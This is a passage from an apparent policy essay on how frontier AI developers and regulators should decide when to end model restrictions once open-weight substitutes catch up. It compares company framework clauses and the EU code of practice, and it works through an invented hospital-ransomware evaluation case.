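Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause in 2025. Under it, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did so, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The February 2026 version instead separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

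The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework states that some safeguards benefit society much less unless every leading developer adopts them, so Google DeepMind's own adoption might depend on what others do. This gives the company more discretion than OpenAI's clause does, because the framework doesn't require a particular release by a rival or a public announcement.

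Meta's February 2025 framework accounted for substitutes when classifying a model's risk. It put a model in the most serious category only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If an equal substitute exists, the model never enters that category, so Meta has no safeguard to loosen or change to announce. This is a reasonable use of marginal risk, but it makes the decision hard for outsiders to notice.

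In all of these versions, the company itself decides whether a rival's model is comparable. Companies revise these documents often, so anyone relying on a clause should check the current wording.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets a developer that signs it do less testing and skip outside evaluation if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must already have been judged safe, which is a stricter standard than being available. The developer must find that the new model creates no materially different route to harm, scores at most negligibly higher on relevant quick benchmarks, and has no known difference in design or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. The developer must also know the reference model in detail. It would know its own earlier model that well, but rarely a rival's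 closed model.

A dangerous model can't serve as a safe reference under the European provision, so a careless release by a rival can't lower the standard. But the provision also doesn't help a developer whose restriction has become pointless because people can download an equally dangerous substitute.

### Grading checks by distance from the frontier

Tse and colleagues propose basing the checks on an open-weight release on how it compares with the best closed models. A release that exceeds them would get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring afterwards. One at the same level would get standardised tests, and one well below would need only simplified tests and industry self-governance.

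This would spare small developers a lot of work, but the proposal gives no number for "well below", so an open-weight model four months behind the frontier could plausibly get either standard or simplified tests. Simplified tests are also a problem when the risk is biological weapons, because a model that can help a novice make one is just as dangerous if it is far behind the frontier.

Comparing an open-weight release with closed models can also understate how much the release adds for attackers, because they face filters on the closed models. The best open-weight model already available is usually a better comparison.

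Tse and colleagues partly address these problems by separating the intensity of testing from the decision to release. They sort models into three zones. A model in the green zone can be released in full, even allowing for altered versions. A model in the yellow zone needs staged or restricted release, and a model that crosses a red line stays unreleased pending re-evaluation. The red lines concern particular harms, so they apply even to models behind the frontier. Tse and colleagues also recommend testing again after any material change to a model's training, tools or form of release.

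### Setting the end at the start

On the day a restriction begins, the developer or agency should decide how it will end, before anyone knows which outcome will suit them. The plan should name a test, a review date and an independent judge, and require a published reason for each decision.

The test plan should specify the harm, the attacker, the tasks, the substitutes and the result that would end the restriction. Zhang suggests describing the attacker by technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Unless these attributes are fixed in advance, a developer can claim parity by testing whichever attacker gives the result it wants. Zhang compares fixing them to writing an analysis plan before a medical trial. The developer can publish the test plan but should keep the tasks themselves private so that other labs can't tune their models to them.

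Reviews should come at intervals shorter than the expected lag. If they come every T weeks and each takes r weeks, a restriction can continue for up to T + r weeks after an equal substitute appears. If reviews come every two months and testing takes three weeks, that delay can reach about 12 weeks. Starting a test whenever a major open-weight model comes out reduces the delay to three weeks. Scheduled reviews are still necessary because a substitute can become easier to use without a new release.

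The four months that export law allows for a foreign-availability decision are too long by this standard. Suppose an equal open-weight model appears four months after a restriction begins, which is the short end of AISI's range for cyber skills. If officials open an assessment that day, they may not decide until month eight, when the restriction will have been useless for four months. Opening the assessment when the restriction begins doesn't solve the problem, because officials could announce in month four that no substitute exists, based on earlier tests, just as one appears. A three-week test started when the model appears would end the restriction before month five. If the restriction costs $60 million a year, as in the earlier example, the four-month decision wastes $20 million and the three-week test about $3.5 million.

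Someone other than the body that imposed the restriction should judge whether substitutes have reached parity. A developer may profit from declaring parity early, and an agency may not want to admit that its control has stopped working. CAISI and Britain's AISI both have the necessary skills. But CAISI, like BIS, is part of the Commerce Department, so it would be a more convincing judge of a company's restriction than of one Commerce imposed.

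The published reason should name the substitute and give the test result, but leave out anything that would help an attacker. If the restriction continues despite a good substitute, the judge should say which users the restriction still stops.

Limits on a hosted model can lapse automatically if the judge doesn't renew them, since the developer can restore them within a day if lifting them proves to be a mistake. Private weights should stay private until someone actively decides to publish them, because nobody can reverse publication.

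Critics can fairly object that such a plan lets the least careful developer decide when everyone else's safeguards end. This is the ratchet problem again, so the judge should also report the comparison with a fixed-date baseline and refuse to count a developer's own open-weight release as the substitute.

### An invented case from launch to removal

Suppose that on 1 February a developer launches a hosted model that is unusually good at breaking into networks. The developer names ransomware in hospitals as the harm. The attackers are a group of five competent but not expert criminals with existing hacking tools, rented servers, $20,000 and three months.

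An independent institute runs 2,000 attempts with each model on a wide range of simulated hospital networks. It removes the open-weight model's safeguards and gives both models the same budget. The restriction on such groups ends when the whole 95 per cent interval for the new model's advantage is below five percentage points. Reviews take place every two months, and any restriction the institute doesn't renew lapses.

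| Date | Success with new model | Success with best open-weight model | Advantage (95% interval) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | 40% | 12% | 28 points (25 to 31) | Filters for the public, full access for vetted defenders |
| 1 April | 40% | 12% | No new model to test | Renew |
| 31 May | 40% | 25% | 15 points (12 to 18) | Renew, and open vetting to small hospitals |
| 26 July | 40% | 39% | 1 point (−2 to 4) | End vetting for business accounts, but keep filters on the public app |
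| 1 October | 40% | 39% | No new model to test | Remove the filters on network attacks |

An open-weight model released on 10 May scored within a point of the new model on a general index, and several customers asked the developer to lift the restriction immediately. The institute's May test, run after the release, showed that the open-weight model was still far behind at breaking into hospitals, so the restriction stayed.

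A stronger open-weight model came out on 5 July, about five months after the launch, giving skilled groups an equal substitute. The institute finished testing it three weeks later. A four-month determination would have required the developer to keep vetting business customers until November.

The institute had to test novices separately, so it gave volunteers an afternoon to find the AI system that would help them most with a harmless hacking exercise. In July nearly all of them chose a famous app with filters, so the institute renewed the filters and published that reason. By late September most found a website that ran an altered version of the July model and required no technical skill. The filters on network attacks were by then keeping little from anyone, and the developer removed them on 1 October.

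It kept monitoring accounts for signs of ransomware. It also kept its biology filters, which had their own test and review dates. It withheld the weights because no open-weight model had yet matched the new one in laboratory troubleshooting.
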